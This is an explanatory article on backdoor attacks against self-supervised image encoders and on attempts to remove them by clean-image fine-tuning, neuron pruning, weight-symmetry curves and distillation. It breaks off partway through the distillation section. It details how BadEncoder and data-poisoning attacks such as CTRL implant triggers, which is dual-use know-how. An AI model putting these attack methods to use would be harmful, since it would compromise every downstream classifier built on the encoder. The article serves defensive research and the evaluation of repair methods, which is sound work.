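# Removing backdoors from compromised self-supervised image encoders by fine-tuning, distillation and unlearning

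## What is a backdoored image encoder, and what counts as repairing it?

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes the picture in a form other programs can use. A self-supervised encoder learns to do this from unlabelled images. Other people can then build classifiers on it, for traffic signs, house numbers or dog breeds, using far fewer labelled examples than they would need to start from scratch. Training a good encoder takes a great deal of data and computing power, so a few well-resourced organisations do it and most users download the result.

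A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a network give an attacker's chosen answer when its input contains a trigger, such as a small white square in one corner. On other inputs, the network works normally. If the backdoor is in an encoder, every downstream classifier (a small classifier trained with labels on the encoder's feature vectors) can inherit it, even if the classifier is built correctly. The encoder's owner could train a new one, but may hope to repair the existing one with less effort, using a small set of trusted images. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how the backdoor was inserted and how its removal is measured.

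### Learning from images without labels

Most of the encoders in this literature come from SimCLR, a training method introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). SimCLR takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two altered copies of each. It crops the image at random and resizes the crop, distorts the colours and blurs the result. The encoder turns each of the $2N$ copies into a feature vector, and a second small network, the projection head, maps each feature vector to a vector $z$. Two copies of the same image form a positive pair, and copies of different images form negative pairs. For a positive pair $(i,j)$ the contrastive loss is

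$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors, the sum runs over the other $2N-1$ copies in the batch, and $\tau$ is a "temperature" that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes high similarities from middling ones. Training adds up this loss over all positive pairs and adjusts both networks to make it small.

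The fraction can be read as the probability of correctly picking, from all the other copies, the one that came from the same picture as copy $i$. An encoder that can't tell which copies match makes all similarities equal, so the fraction is $1/(2N-1)$, and with 256 images in the batch the loss is $\log 511$, about 6.2. The loss falls as the two copies of one picture move together and everything else moves away. The other images in the batch supply all the negatives, so SimCLR needs no stored bank of earlier features, as *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) points out.

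Two related methods, MoCo and BYOL, recur in the experiments. MoCo uses the same kind of loss but draws its negatives from a queue of features computed for earlier batches. BYOL uses no negatives and trains one network to predict the features that a slowly updated copy of itself produces for another view of the same image.

Self-supervised training uses no class labels, yet pictures of the same kind of thing tend to end up with similar features, which makes the encoder useful afterwards. To build a downstream classifier, one discards the projection head, freezes the encoder, runs labelled images through it, and trains a small network on the resulting feature vectors by ordinary supervised learning. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) uses a small network with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 neurons. Its encoders learn from CIFAR10 (50,000 small training photographs in ten classes) or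 STL10 (a similar ten-class collection with many unlabelled images). The downstream tasks include GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign) and SVHN (digits from house numbers).

The classifier receives only the encoder's features, not the picture. If the encoder maps a stop sign with a white square on it to the features of a priority sign, the classifier has no way to identify it as a stop sign.

### Tampering with a finished encoder

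BadEncoder, the attack that gives Jia and colleagues' paper its name, produces exactly that confusion, and does so directly. The attacker starts with a clean encoder $f$, a collection of unlabelled images, a trigger $e$, and at least one reference image $r$ from the target class, which can come from the web. The attacker then fine-tunes a copy $f'$ of the encoder to minimise a weighted sum of three terms. With a single reference image they are

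$$L_0 = -\,\mathrm{mean}_x\; s\big(f'(x\oplus e),\, f'(r)\big),\quad L_1 = -\,s\big(f'(r),\, f(r)\big),\quad L_2 = -\,\mathrm{mean}_x\; s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

where $x\oplus e$ is image $x$ with the trigger stamped on it and $s$ is again a similarity between feature vectors. $L_0$ pulls every triggered image towards the reference image. $L_1$ keeps the reference image where the clean encoder had it, so that a classifier will still recognise it as, say, a truck. $L_2$ holds untriggered images in place, and this keeps the attack invisible in ordinary use.

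With a 10-by-10-pixel white square as the trigger on 32-by-32 images, the attack caused the classifier to assign 99.73% of triggered STL10 images to the target class. Accuracy on untriggered images was 76.18%, against 76.14% with the clean encoder. Jia and colleagues also removed the loss terms one at a time. The attack success rate was 9.48% without $L_0$ and 59.15% without $L_1$. Without $L_2$, accuracy fell to about 50% and the attack failed as well, because the damaged classifier no longer classified the reference image as a truck. The same dependence on the classifier appeared when they replaced the reference image with two other trucks, which gave success rates of 11.64% and 0.23%. The backdoor ties the trigger to a region of feature space, so the attack works only if the classifier later trained on the encoder assigns that region to the target class.

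Feng, Tao and colleagues, in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, measured how similar a trigger makes the feature vectors of different images. They took 1,024 random CIFAR10 images and computed the average cosine similarity between their feature vectors. In a clean encoder it was 0.22, and stamping a trigger on all the images raised it only to 0.29. In a backdoored encoder it was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it, so the feature vectors of the triggered images pointed in almost the same direction.

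### Poisoning the training images

BadEncoder requires the attacker to control the encoder before the victim downloads it, either as its original provider or by republishing a doctored copy. Poisoning the training data requires much less access. Self-supervised training uses large numbers of images scraped from the web that nobody inspects, so an attacker can post altered images and wait for someone to collect them.

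Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* that this works, using an attack now called SSL-Backdoor (BASSL in some later papers). They pasted a small coloured patch at random positions on half the images of one class in ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes. The patch appeared on about 650 images, or 0.5% of the dataset. The victim then trained an encoder in the usual way.

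Saha and colleagues hypothesize that this creates a backdoor, even though the training uses no labels, because the patch is an unusually easy feature to learn. It looks nearly the same in both copies of an image, so a network that detects it can satisfy the loss easily. Since the patch appears only on, say, Rottweilers, the network learns to treat it as part of a Rottweiler's appearance. Another possible explanation is that the patch sometimes survives in only one of the two copies, so the loss pulls the network's representation of the patch towards that of a dog without it. They tested this by forcing the patch into one copy only. The number of other images mistaken for the target class fell from 461 to 52, which counts against the second explanation but doesn't prove theirs.

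*An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) introduces CTRL, which also poisons the training data but uses a different trigger. A random crop can easily cut off a patch in one place. CTRL instead converts the image into its frequency components and strengthens a few of them in the colour channels, to which human eyes are not very sensitive. This adds a faint ripple across the whole image that people don't notice and that almost any crop still contains.

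Li and colleagues also offer a small derivation of why poisoned images alone are enough. Suppose that the features of a triggered image are roughly a mixture, $f(x\oplus r) \approx (1-\alpha)f(x) + \alpha f(r)$, where $x$ is an image of the target class, $r$ is now the trigger, and $\alpha$ says how strongly the trigger shows. Training maximises the similarity between two altered copies of this triggered image. Writing $x^+$ and $r^+$ for the second copy's ingredients and multiplying out gives

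$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^{\mathsf T}\! f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)^{\mathsf T}\! f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)^{\mathsf T}\! f(r^+) + f(r)^{\mathsf T}\! f(x^+)\big]$$

The first term is ordinary learning about the class, and the second makes the encoder consistent about the trigger. The third, the cross term, does the harm by rewarding the encoder for giving the trigger and the target class similar features. The mixture assumption holds only approximately for real encoders, but it implies that the cross term should be weak when the trigger is very faint and also when it is so strong that it obscures the image. Li and colleagues tested this by varying the trigger's strength, and found that both the mixing of features and the attack success rate rose to 100% and then fell back to zero.

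### Why one attack reaches 99% and the others often do not

The BadEncoder attacker directly optimises the distance between triggered images and the target, for as many steps as needed. The poisoning attacker can only make the association between trigger and target easy to learn, and hope that someone else's training run picks it up. The attacker has no control over that run's random crops and colour changes, which may spoil the trigger. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) makes the same distinction in its experiments, where BadEncoder requires control of the training process and CTRL alters 0.5% of the images.

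The results broadly follow this pattern but vary widely. Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training images and compared the attacks on CIFAR10. Across three training methods, SSL-Backdoor succeeded on 33% to 53% of triggered images and CTRL on 62% to 85%. Both did much worse on ImageNet-100, where SSL-Backdoor succeeded on 6% to 10% and CTRL on 20% to 39%. When they fixed the SSL-Backdoor patch in the lower right corner, where crops often remove it, the attack did no better than chance.

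Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *SSL-Cleanse*, a paper on detecting and removing these backdoors, started from poisoned encoders with attack success rates between 32% and 82%. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, changed SSL-Backdoor's default poisoning rate to make sure that the attack worked. Its success rates were then 38% to 82%, compared with about 99% for BadEncoder on the same three downstream tasks.

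Poisoning can still be harmful. An attacker can use a faint ripple in the training images and a stronger one during the attack. With the strongest ripple that Li and colleagues tried, CTRL reached a 99% attack success rate on CIFAR10. Newer attacks, including BLTO and DRUPE, are designed to make the backdoor harder to notice or remove. The starting success rate matters when judging claims about repair, because reducing it from 38% to 10% is a smaller achievement than reducing it from 99% to 10%.

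### What the defender has to work with

The defender in this literature has full access to the encoder's weights and a clean set, which is a small collection of trusted images without labels. The clean set is usually between 1% and 10% of the size of the pretraining data. Han, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, allow 2,000 images (4% of CIFAR10). Han, Song and colleagues allow 5% in their distillation study, and Zheng and colleagues use between 5% and 10%.

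The defender has no labels, so it can check whether a repaired encoder still separates cats from dogs only by building a classifier with labels from elsewhere. It also doesn't know the trigger or the target class. In most cases it doesn't know what the encoder will be used for either, because encoders are released so that other people can use them for tasks their makers never thought of.

That last gap matters because a defender who builds a classifier on the suspect encoder and runs an existing backdoor detector on it can miss the backdoor by choosing the wrong task. Feng and colleagues tested this approach with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and flags a backdoor when one class's trigger is unusually small, indicated by an index above 2. The attack target was a digit from SVHN. On an SVHN classifier the index was 2.18, so the detector caught the backdoor.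 On STL10 and GTSRB classifiers built on the same encoder, it was 1.23 and 1.49, so the encoder passed as clean.

Training a new encoder from scratch is expensive. Jia and colleagues made 1,000 passes over the data to train their encoders on CIFAR10, which is a toy problem. CLIP, OpenAI's widely used encoder, was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. Saha and colleagues remark that many research groups cannot afford thorough experiments with self-supervised training, and Feng and colleagues say ordinary users download encoders because of the expense. The defender also may not have the original images, and if the backdoor came from poisoned images, retraining on the same collection would put it back. Training only on the clean set avoids the poison, but a few thousand images are a poor substitute for the original collection. The suspect encoder already has most of what the defender wants,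 so a repair tries to keep that while removing the backdoor.

### Two measurements, one of them ambiguous

Researchers judge a repair by building downstream classifiers on the repaired encoder and measuring two things. Let $h$ be such a classifier together with its encoder, and let $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ be the test images with their true classes. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered images that the classifier gets right:

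$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[h(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the classifier assigns to the target class $t$. In their distillation study, Han and colleagues print it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[h(x_i\oplus e)=t\big]$$

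with the sum over every test image, including those that belong to the target class anyway. The alternative leaves them out:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{others}} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i\neq t}\mathbf 1\big[h(x_i\oplus e)=t\big]}{\#\{i: y_i\neq t\}}$$

Zheng and colleagues use a measure close to this second version. They count only triggered images that the classifier misclassifies as the target class, and divide by the number of images evaluated. They don't specify whether that number includes target-class images. Saha and colleagues report the raw number of false positives instead of a ratio, where a false positive is an image of another class that the classifier assigns to the target class.

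The choice of formula can change the attack success rate even when the encoder has no backdoor. Suppose we stamp the trigger on 1,000 test images, 100 from each of ten classes, and the target class is "truck". If the encoder is clean and the classifier on it is perfect, the trigger has no effect, and the classifier labels only the 100 images of trucks as trucks. The first formula counts those images as successes, so the attack success rate is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The second excludes them, so the rate is 0 out of 900, or 0%.

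At the other extreme, where the backdoor captures every triggered image, both formulas give 100%. In between, as long as the classifier still labels stamped trucks as trucks, the first formula gives 10% plus nine tenths of the second formula's result. A reported 12% under the first formula would then mean that the trigger diverts only about 2% of the images it is supposed to divert.

Even with the second formula, zero is the right target only for a perfect classifier, because real classifiers make mistakes without any backdoor. If the clean classifier is 76% accurate on the stamped images and its errors fall evenly on the nine wrong classes, it recognises 76 of the 100 trucks and mistakes 24 of the 900 other images for trucks. The first formula still gives exactly 10%, and the second gives 24 out of 900, or 2.7%.

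Li and colleagues' failed attacks fit this arithmetic. The SSL-Backdoor variant with the patch fixed in a corner had a success rate of 10.5% to 11.2% on CIFAR10, which has ten classes, and 1.1% to 1.3% on ImageNet-100, which has a hundred. Without a backdoor, the expected rates would be about 10% and 1%.

The safest way to find the right target is to measure it, as Jia and colleagues did by stamping the same trigger on the same test images and classifying them with a clean encoder.

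| Encoder trained on | Downstream task | Attack success, clean encoder | Attack success after BadEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | GTSRB | 2.79% | 98.64% |
| CIFAR10 | SVHN | 37.53% | 99.14% |
| CIFAR10 | STL10 | 10.38% | 99.73% |
| STL10 | GTSRB | 1.67% | 95.04% |
| STL10 | SVHN | 46.11% | 97.64% |
| STL10 | CIFAR10 | 12.30% | 98.51% |

The ten-class photograph tasks land near 10%, as expected, and the traffic signs, with 43 classes, come out much lower. Jia and colleagues attribute SVHN's high baseline to the choice of target, the digit one, which is the most common class. That is probably only part of the explanation, since ones make up about a fifth of the SVHN test images. The clean classifiers were also poor on this task, with accuracies of 55% to 59%, and a weak classifier that favours the most common class would produce the rest. A perfectly repaired SVHN encoder could therefore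 have an attack success rate of 37%, which would look like a badly failed repair.

Repair papers sometimes cite this baseline. In their mutual-information paper, Han and colleagues explain leftover attack success rates of 10% to 20% by saying that a clean classifier sends a similar share of triggered images to the target class. For a balanced ten-class task, that is plausible near 10%. Supporting it at 20% would require measuring a clean classifier on the same task and trigger, and they don't report such a measurement alongside their results.

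An encoder is repaired when the classifier assigns triggered images to the target class no more often than it would with a clean encoder, and clean accuracy stays close to what it was. Both conditions are necessary. Replacing all the weights with random numbers would destroy any backdoor, but it would also make the encoder useless. A lower attack success rate is not always better. In the example with 1,000 stamped images, 100 of which show trucks, a score of 2% under the first formula would mean that the classifier labelled only 20 images as trucks and so missed at least 80 real ones.

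## Does fine-tuning on clean images remove the backdoor?

The simplest repair is to keep training the encoder on images the defender trusts. The encoder learned the backdoor during training, so further training without the trigger might gradually remove it. In published tests this works surprisingly well, but it usually lowers accuracy, and it is hard to tell from the usual measurements how much of the backdoor remains.

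### Training without labels

To fine-tune an encoder without labels, the defender starts from the suspect weights and continues the contrastive training described above, using only the clean set. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or guess the target class. Han and colleagues, whose two papers supply most of the evidence, don't specify their fine-tuning loss in either one. The contrastive loss is the natural choice, since their defender has no labels and they use the same loss elsewhere in the experiments.

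Users of encoders usually mean something different by fine-tuning. Someone who wants to recognise traffic signs may download an encoder, attach a classifier, and train both together on labelled signs. This adapts the encoder to one task, whereas the defender wants a repaired encoder that is safe for every task. In the experiments below, the encoder's weights stay fixed after the repair, and only the classifier learns from labels. A user's later fine-tuning can weaken or erase a backdoor, but users can't depend on this, because Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) showed in *Poison-then-Hide* that an encoder can carry a backdoor that emerges only when someone fine-tunes it.

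### Why clean images might leave the backdoor alone

There is a simple argument that fine-tuning on clean images shouldn't work at all. As an illustration, take an encoder that outputs a single number:

$$f = 1\cdot s + 5\cdot t$$

Here $s$ measures an ordinary property of the image and lies between $-1$ and $1$. The trigger feature $t$ is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 on every clean image. Outputs therefore lie between $-1$ and $1$ for clean images and between 4 and 6 for triggered ones.

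Let $b$ be the weight on the trigger feature, which starts at 5. Training changes $b$ in proportion to the gradient of the loss $L$, and for a single image that gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\cdot t$$

On a clean image $t=0$, so the gradient is zero. A contrastive loss compares many images at once, but each image's contribution to the gradient has its own $t$ as a factor, so the total is still zero. The clean images therefore carry no information about $b$, however many the defender has.

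Only weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, still changes $b$. With a decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.01, each step multiplies $b$ by $1-0.000005$. After 10,000 steps, or roughly 1,250 passes over a clean set of 2,000 images in batches of 256, $b$ is still about 4.76. Halving $b$ would take about 139,000 steps.

The toy encoder is a poor model of real ones because it assumes that clean images contain nothing resembling the trigger. A white square has edges, corners and brightness, and so do road markings, shirts and the sides of lorries. Suppose a clean picture has a trace of the feature, $t=0.1$, and the random crop removes it from one of the two copies. If training penalises the squared difference between the two outputs, and $s$ is the same in both, the penalty is $(0.1b)^2$ and its gradient is $0.02b$. At the same learning rate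 and decay, $b$ now falls from 5 to about 0.64 in 10,000 steps. A small overlap between the trigger and ordinary pictures is therefore enough to make fine-tuning effective. Real networks also use the same weights for many features, so adjusting the ordinary features disturbs the response to the trigger.

### Deleting neurons instead

If backdoor neurons are inactive on clean images, the defender can look for inactive neurons and delete them. Fine-pruning runs the clean set through the network, removes neurons that Jin and colleagues describe as inactive on clean inputs, and then fine-tunes the rest. This would work perfectly in the toy encoder, because the $t$ term never activates on clean images and deleting it leaves $f=s$. In a real encoder, however, a neuron that is inactive on photographs of animals and vehicles may be one that a future user needs for recognizing digits.

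In their distillation study, Han and colleagues describe fine-pruning as recording which neurons are most active and pruning those, rather than the least active. If activity is recorded on clean images, this would remove the neurons the encoder relies on most. The description is probably a mistake, but it leaves some doubt about what their fine-pruning results measure.

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) removes neurons that are sensitive to small, deliberately harmful changes to a network's weights. The method is based on the idea that these changes disrupt backdoor neurons more than ordinary ones. For each neuron, ANP learns a mask value, which sets how much of the neuron to keep so that the network still works under such changes. In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, the experiments on ordinary classifiers trained with labels run ANP for 2,000 steps and then delete every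 neuron whose mask value is below 0.2.

ANP normally uses labels to decide which changes to neurons are harmful. To apply it to encoders, Han and colleagues use the gradient of the contrastive loss instead, and prune the neurons most sensitive to harmful changes. This could plausibly expose a backdoor without the trigger, because a change that activates the backdoor would give unrelated images similar features, which the contrastive loss penalises. But other kinds of damage also raise the loss, so a sensitive neuron isn't necessarily part of the backdoor.

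### How much of the attack survives

Han and colleagues tested all three methods in both papers. The mutual-information paper reports averages over six combinations of encoder and downstream task, and the distillation study reports averages over three tasks. All the encoders were trained on CIFAR10. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent.

| Attack | Paper | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | ANP |
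|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | Mutual information | 76.30 / 97.67 | 68.17 / 17.54 | 69.64 / 20.99 | 69.29 / 32.49 |
| BadEncoder | Distillation | 75.92 / 99.17 | 68.03 / 21.60 | 64.09 / 24.51 | 60.70 / 29.42 |
| SSL-Backdoor | Mutual information | 72.92 / 50.68 | 70.37 / 16.94 | 70.44 / 20.48 | 70.70 / 13.74 |
| SSL-Backdoor | Distillation | 72.83 / 62.01 | 69.81 / 13.91 | 68.81 / 17.53 | 62.25 / 10.80 |

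Two of the BadEncoder averages given here differ from those printed in the distillation study. The study prints an average attack success of 29.51% after fine-pruning, but the three individual results (8.93%, 40.02% and 24.59%) average 24.51%. Fine-pruning was therefore about five points better than ANP, although the printed figure makes it look no better. The study also prints 99.73% for the unrepaired encoders, but the individual results average 99.17%.

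Plain fine-tuning reduced BadEncoder's success rate more than either pruning method in both papers. Han and colleagues suggest that the theory behind the pruning methods holds for supervised learning but doesn't apply well to self-supervised encoders. Against SSL-Backdoor, ANP left the lowest attack success rate, but in the distillation study it lowered accuracy by more than ten points.

ANP's results also differed widely between the two papers. For a CIFAR10 encoder backdoored with BadEncoder, with STL10 as the downstream task, the attack success rate after ANP was 75.93% in one paper and 38.55% in the other. On traffic signs, accuracy after ANP was 76.94% in one and 55.44% in the other. Han and colleagues themselves call neuron-based defences unstable and dependent on their parameters, and these figures support that.

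The averages probably understate how well fine-tuning worked. Even a clean encoder would have an attack success rate above zero, so part of the 17.54% is probably not due to the backdoor. The next table compares fine-tuned CIFAR10 encoders, all attacked with BadEncoder, with the clean encoders that Jia and colleagues measured.

| Downstream task | Clean encoder | Fine-tuned, mutual-information paper | Fine-tuned, distillation study |
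|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 2.79% | 5.00% | 5.23% |
| SVHN | 37.53% | 33.77% | 37.06% |
| STL10 | 10.38% | 17.71% | 22.51% |

The distillation study's attack success rates for the unrepaired encoders match Jia and colleagues' published rates to two decimal places, so it probably used the same encoders, which makes this comparison particularly close. SVHN, which contributes most to the averages, shows no sign of a remaining backdoor. Attack success was only two to three points above the clean encoder's on traffic signs, but 7 to 12 points above it on STL10.

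Fine-tuning therefore did much more than the toy encoder predicts. One likely reason is that the trigger overlaps with ordinary pictures. Another is that BadEncoder depends on the downstream classifier. Fine-tuning could move the features of real trucks while leaving those of triggered images where they were, and a classifier trained on the new features might then assign the triggered images to some other class. The attack success rate would fall even though the encoder still responded strongly to the trigger. Neither paper reports how often the classifier labels triggered images correctly, which would distinguish this from a real repair.

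Related evidence suggests that a low attack success rate can be misleading. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) examines models after purification and finds that current methods tend to stop too early, when the attack success rate is low but the model is still close to the backdoored one. The exception was a method that trains on real triggered examples, which moved the model much further away and made it more robust, but a defender normally has no such examples. If fine-tuned encoders behave the same way, some of those in the tables may still be close to encoders with working backdoors.

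### Where the accuracy goes

Han and colleagues attribute the accuracy loss to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it adapts to new data. They observed it in encoders they had fine-tuned to use as teachers for distillation. These encoders also retained some of the backdoor.

Fine-tuning on a small clean set is likely to make the encoder forget some of what it learned. In the original training, the encoder had to tell 50,000 pictures apart, which rewarded a wide range of features. Telling 2,000 pictures apart is easier, and the encoder can do it partly by learning the peculiarities of those pictures. Features that don't help tell them apart can drift, and nothing in the contrastive loss restores them. The SSLDefender paper, covered in the later comparison of methods, reports much larger accuracy losses from fine-tuning.

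However, forgetting doesn't explain all of the measured loss. Fine-tuning the backdoored CIFAR10 encoder lowered its SVHN accuracy from 68.71% to 55.12%, the largest drop in the BadEncoder results, but a clean CIFAR10 encoder tested by Han and colleagues reached only 57.01%. BadEncoder seems to have made the encoder better at digits, perhaps because the attack's training changed its features, so most of the drop was probably the loss of that improvement. Across the three tasks, the fine-tuned encoder was about 10 points less accurate than the backdoored one but only 5.6 points less accurate than the clean one.

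In the mutual-information paper, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 points after BadEncoder and 2.6 after SSL-Backdoor. On STL10, it fell by 10.2 and 2.0 points. The small size of the clean set doesn't explain this difference, because both attacks were tested with the same number of clean images. One possible reason is that an SSL-Backdoor encoder has just finished ordinary contrastive training, so more of it changes little. BadEncoder finishes with a different objective, and going back to the contrastive loss may move the weights further. Neither paper tests this.

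### Taking a longer route through weight space

If fine-tuning leaves the encoder's weights too close to their backdoored values, a defender could try to move them further away. Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), introduced in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, does this while training only on clean images.

TSC exploits the arbitrary order of neurons in a layer. If two neurons swap places and their outgoing connections move with them, the network computes the same function, but its list of weights changes. The swapped network is therefore at a different point in weight space, the space of all possible weight settings. Networks partway between the two points generally don't compute the same function.

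The toy encoder shows why that might help. Suppose it has two neurons, one that reads $s$ with an output weight of 1 and one that reads $t$ with an output weight of 5. After its weights are averaged with those of the swapped copy, both neurons read $(s+t)/2$ and have an output weight of 3. For positive inputs the output is $3s+3t$, so the trigger's weight has fallen from 5 to 3 and the ordinary feature's has risen from 1 to 3. More importantly, the two features now share neurons, so training on clean images can affect the backdoor, which it couldn't do in the original arrangement. If that training restores the old response to $s$ by reducing both output weights from 3 to 1, the output becomes $s+t$, and the trigger's weight falls to 1 as well.

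TSC doesn't take a plain average. It trains a curve between the two sets of weights, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$:

$$\gamma(u) = (1-u)^2\theta_A + 2u(1-u)\theta_C + u^2\theta_B$$

The position $u$ runs from 0 at one end of the curve to 1 at the other, and a third set of weights, $\theta_C$, bends the curve. Training starts with $\theta_C$ halfway between the ends. Each step picks a random $u$, builds the network at that position, computes its contrastive loss on clean images and adjusts only $\theta_C$. The resulting curve passes through networks that work well on clean images, and the loss has no term for preserving the backdoor.

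For an encoder, one round of TSC goes as follows:

1. Make a copy of the encoder and reorder its neurons so that, on the clean images, they match the original's neurons as badly as possible.
2. Train a curve from the original to the reordered copy, and take the network at $u=0.25$. This network should have lost much of the backdoor, but also some accuracy.
3. Reorder that network's neurons so that they match the original's as well as possible.
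4. Train another curve, from the original to the realigned network, and again take the point at $u=0.25$. This recovers accuracy.

For SimCLR encoders, each curve takes 200 passes over the clean set, a brief fine-tuning follows each round, and the whole procedure runs twice. If the clean set is 5% of the full dataset, the four curves together use about as many images as 40 passes over all the data, compared with 1,000 passes in Jia and colleagues' original training.

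The theorem behind TSC shows that the upper bound on the loss is higher along a curve between badly matched networks than along one between well-matched networks. A higher bound allows the loss on triggered images to rise but doesn't force it to, so the theorem falls short of the proof of increased loss claimed in the paper's summary. The bound also rises for clean images, which is why TSC needs the second curve.

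The evidence for TSC is therefore experimental. The paper compares it with mode connectivity repair (MCR), an earlier method that trains a curve between the backdoored network and a slightly fine-tuned copy, without reordering neurons. The results below are for SimCLR encoders attacked with BadEncoder and give attack success rates, then clean accuracies, in per cent.

| Encoder and downstream task | Attack success, no repair | Attack success, MCR | Attack success, TSC | Accuracy, no repair | Accuracy, MCR | Accuracy, TSC |
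|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, STL10 | 99.65 | 7.92 | 4.44 | 76.74 | 74.93 | 71.11 |
| CIFAR10, GTSRB | 98.79 | 0.54 | 1.68 | 81.12 | 75.51 | 77.57 |
| CIFAR10, SVHN | 98.71 | 65.58 | 10.26 | 63.12 | 57.35 | 64.13 |
| ImageNet, STL10 | 98.99 | 2.08 | 3.11 | 94.93 | 90.20 | 86.99 |
| ImageNet, GTSRB | 99.76 | 0.13 | 6.47 | 75.94 | 72.38 | 69.47 |
| ImageNet, SVHN | 99.21 | 34.15 | 3.64 | 72.64 | 71.27 | 66.44 |

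On photographs and traffic signs, MCR removed nearly all of the attack, often with less damage to accuracy than TSC. TSC did better on SVHN, where MCR left attack success rates of 66% and 34%. TSC also did much better against CTRL, the attack that hides a faint ripple in the training images. On CIFAR10 itself, TSC reduced CTRL's success rate from 93.84% to 3.95% and lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points, while MCR left the success rate at 44.64%. An attacker who knew about TSC and trained the backdoor to survive along such a curve did no better. After the repair, that attack's success rate was about 5% or less on all three CIFAR10 tasks.

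The encoder experiments don't include plain fine-tuning, so these figures don't show whether TSC beats it. MCR is the closest comparison, but it trains one curve while TSC trains four, so some of TSC's advantage may come from the extra training rather than the reordering. The attack success rates also aren't directly comparable with Han and colleagues'. The TSC paper defines the rate as the share of attack samples misclassified as the target, which seems to exclude images that belong to the target class. If so, a clean encoder would score only a few per cent on a ten-class task, not 10%.

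The clearest evidence for TSC comes from an experiment on CLIP. The defender had about 120,000 captioned photographs from MS-COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, whereas CLIP was trained on 400 million. With STL10 as the downstream task, MCR left the attack success rate above 99%. TSC reduced it to 0.67%, but also lowered accuracy from 97.07% to 94.15%.

The same experiment shows forgetting. Accuracy fell by about 10 points on traffic signs and 7 on CIFAR10, but rose by more than 2 on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs that resembles MS-COCO. Accuracy fell further when CLIP classified images by comparing them with written labels instead of using a trained classifier, dropping from 69.95% to 41.59% on CIFAR10. The repaired encoder kept the abilities that the clean images exercised but lost some of the others, which is a serious problem for a defender who doesn't know what the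 encoder will be used for.

Such a defender may also not know whether the encoder has a backdoor. Applying TSC to a clean encoder still lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points on each of the six SimCLR combinations.

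## Can a new network learn from a backdoored encoder without copying the backdoor?

Fine-tuning starts from the suspect encoder's weights and tries to change the ones that carry the backdoor. Distillation instead trains a new network to imitate the suspect encoder on clean images, and the defender then uses the new network in its place. If clean images don't activate the backdoor, the new network could copy the useful behaviour without encountering the harmful behaviour. Experiments largely support this when the new network starts from fresh weights, but a small clean set limits how much useful behaviour it can copy.

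### Imitating features

Distillation began as a way to compress a large classifier into a smaller one. The network that serves as the model is the teacher, and the network that imitates it is the student. A student classifier usually learns to match the teacher's class probabilities. An encoder has no classes, so its student has to match feature vectors instead. A training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of images from the clean set.
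2. Run the same images through the teacher $f_T$ and the student $f_S$.
3. Measure how far the student's feature vectors are from the teacher's.
4. Adjust the student's weights to reduce that distance, and leave the teacher's weights fixed.

The simplest measure of distance is the squared difference, averaged over the images:

$$L = \mathrm{mean}_x\,\lVert f_S(x)-f_T(x)\rVert^2$$

The defender needs no labels and no knowledge of the trigger or the target class. After many passes over the clean set, the defender builds downstream classifiers on the student.

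Distillation should get more out of a small clean set than contrastive training does, because the teacher supplies a feature vector for each picture that reflects what the teacher learned from its full training set. Contrastive training uses only the information about which altered copies come from the same picture.

### Why the starting weights matter

In the two-feature example from the previous section, the backdoored encoder computes $f_T = 1\cdot s + 5\cdot t$, where $t$ is the trigger feature. Let a new student compute $f_S = a\cdot s + b\cdot t$, with $b$ starting at a small random value such as 0.1. For one image, the gradient of the squared difference is

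$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = 2\,(f_S-f_T)\,t$$

On a clean image $t=0$, so the gradient for the trigger weight $b$ is zero, and $b$ stays near 0.1 while $a$ moves to 1. The gradient for the trigger weight was also zero in fine-tuning, but there the weight stayed near 5 because it started there.

Real students can still inherit the backdoor, most obviously when they start from the backdoored weights, as some distillation methods do. A fresh student can also learn it if ordinary images resemble the trigger. Suppose every clean image contains a trace of the trigger feature, $t=0.1$, and the student already matches the teacher on $s$. The gradient is now $0.02(b-5)$, so training raises $b$ towards the teacher's value of 5. With the learning rate and weight decay used earlier, $b$ rises from 0.1 to about 4.3 in 10,000 steps. The overlap that helped fine-tuning weaken the backdoor therefore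 helps the student copy it.

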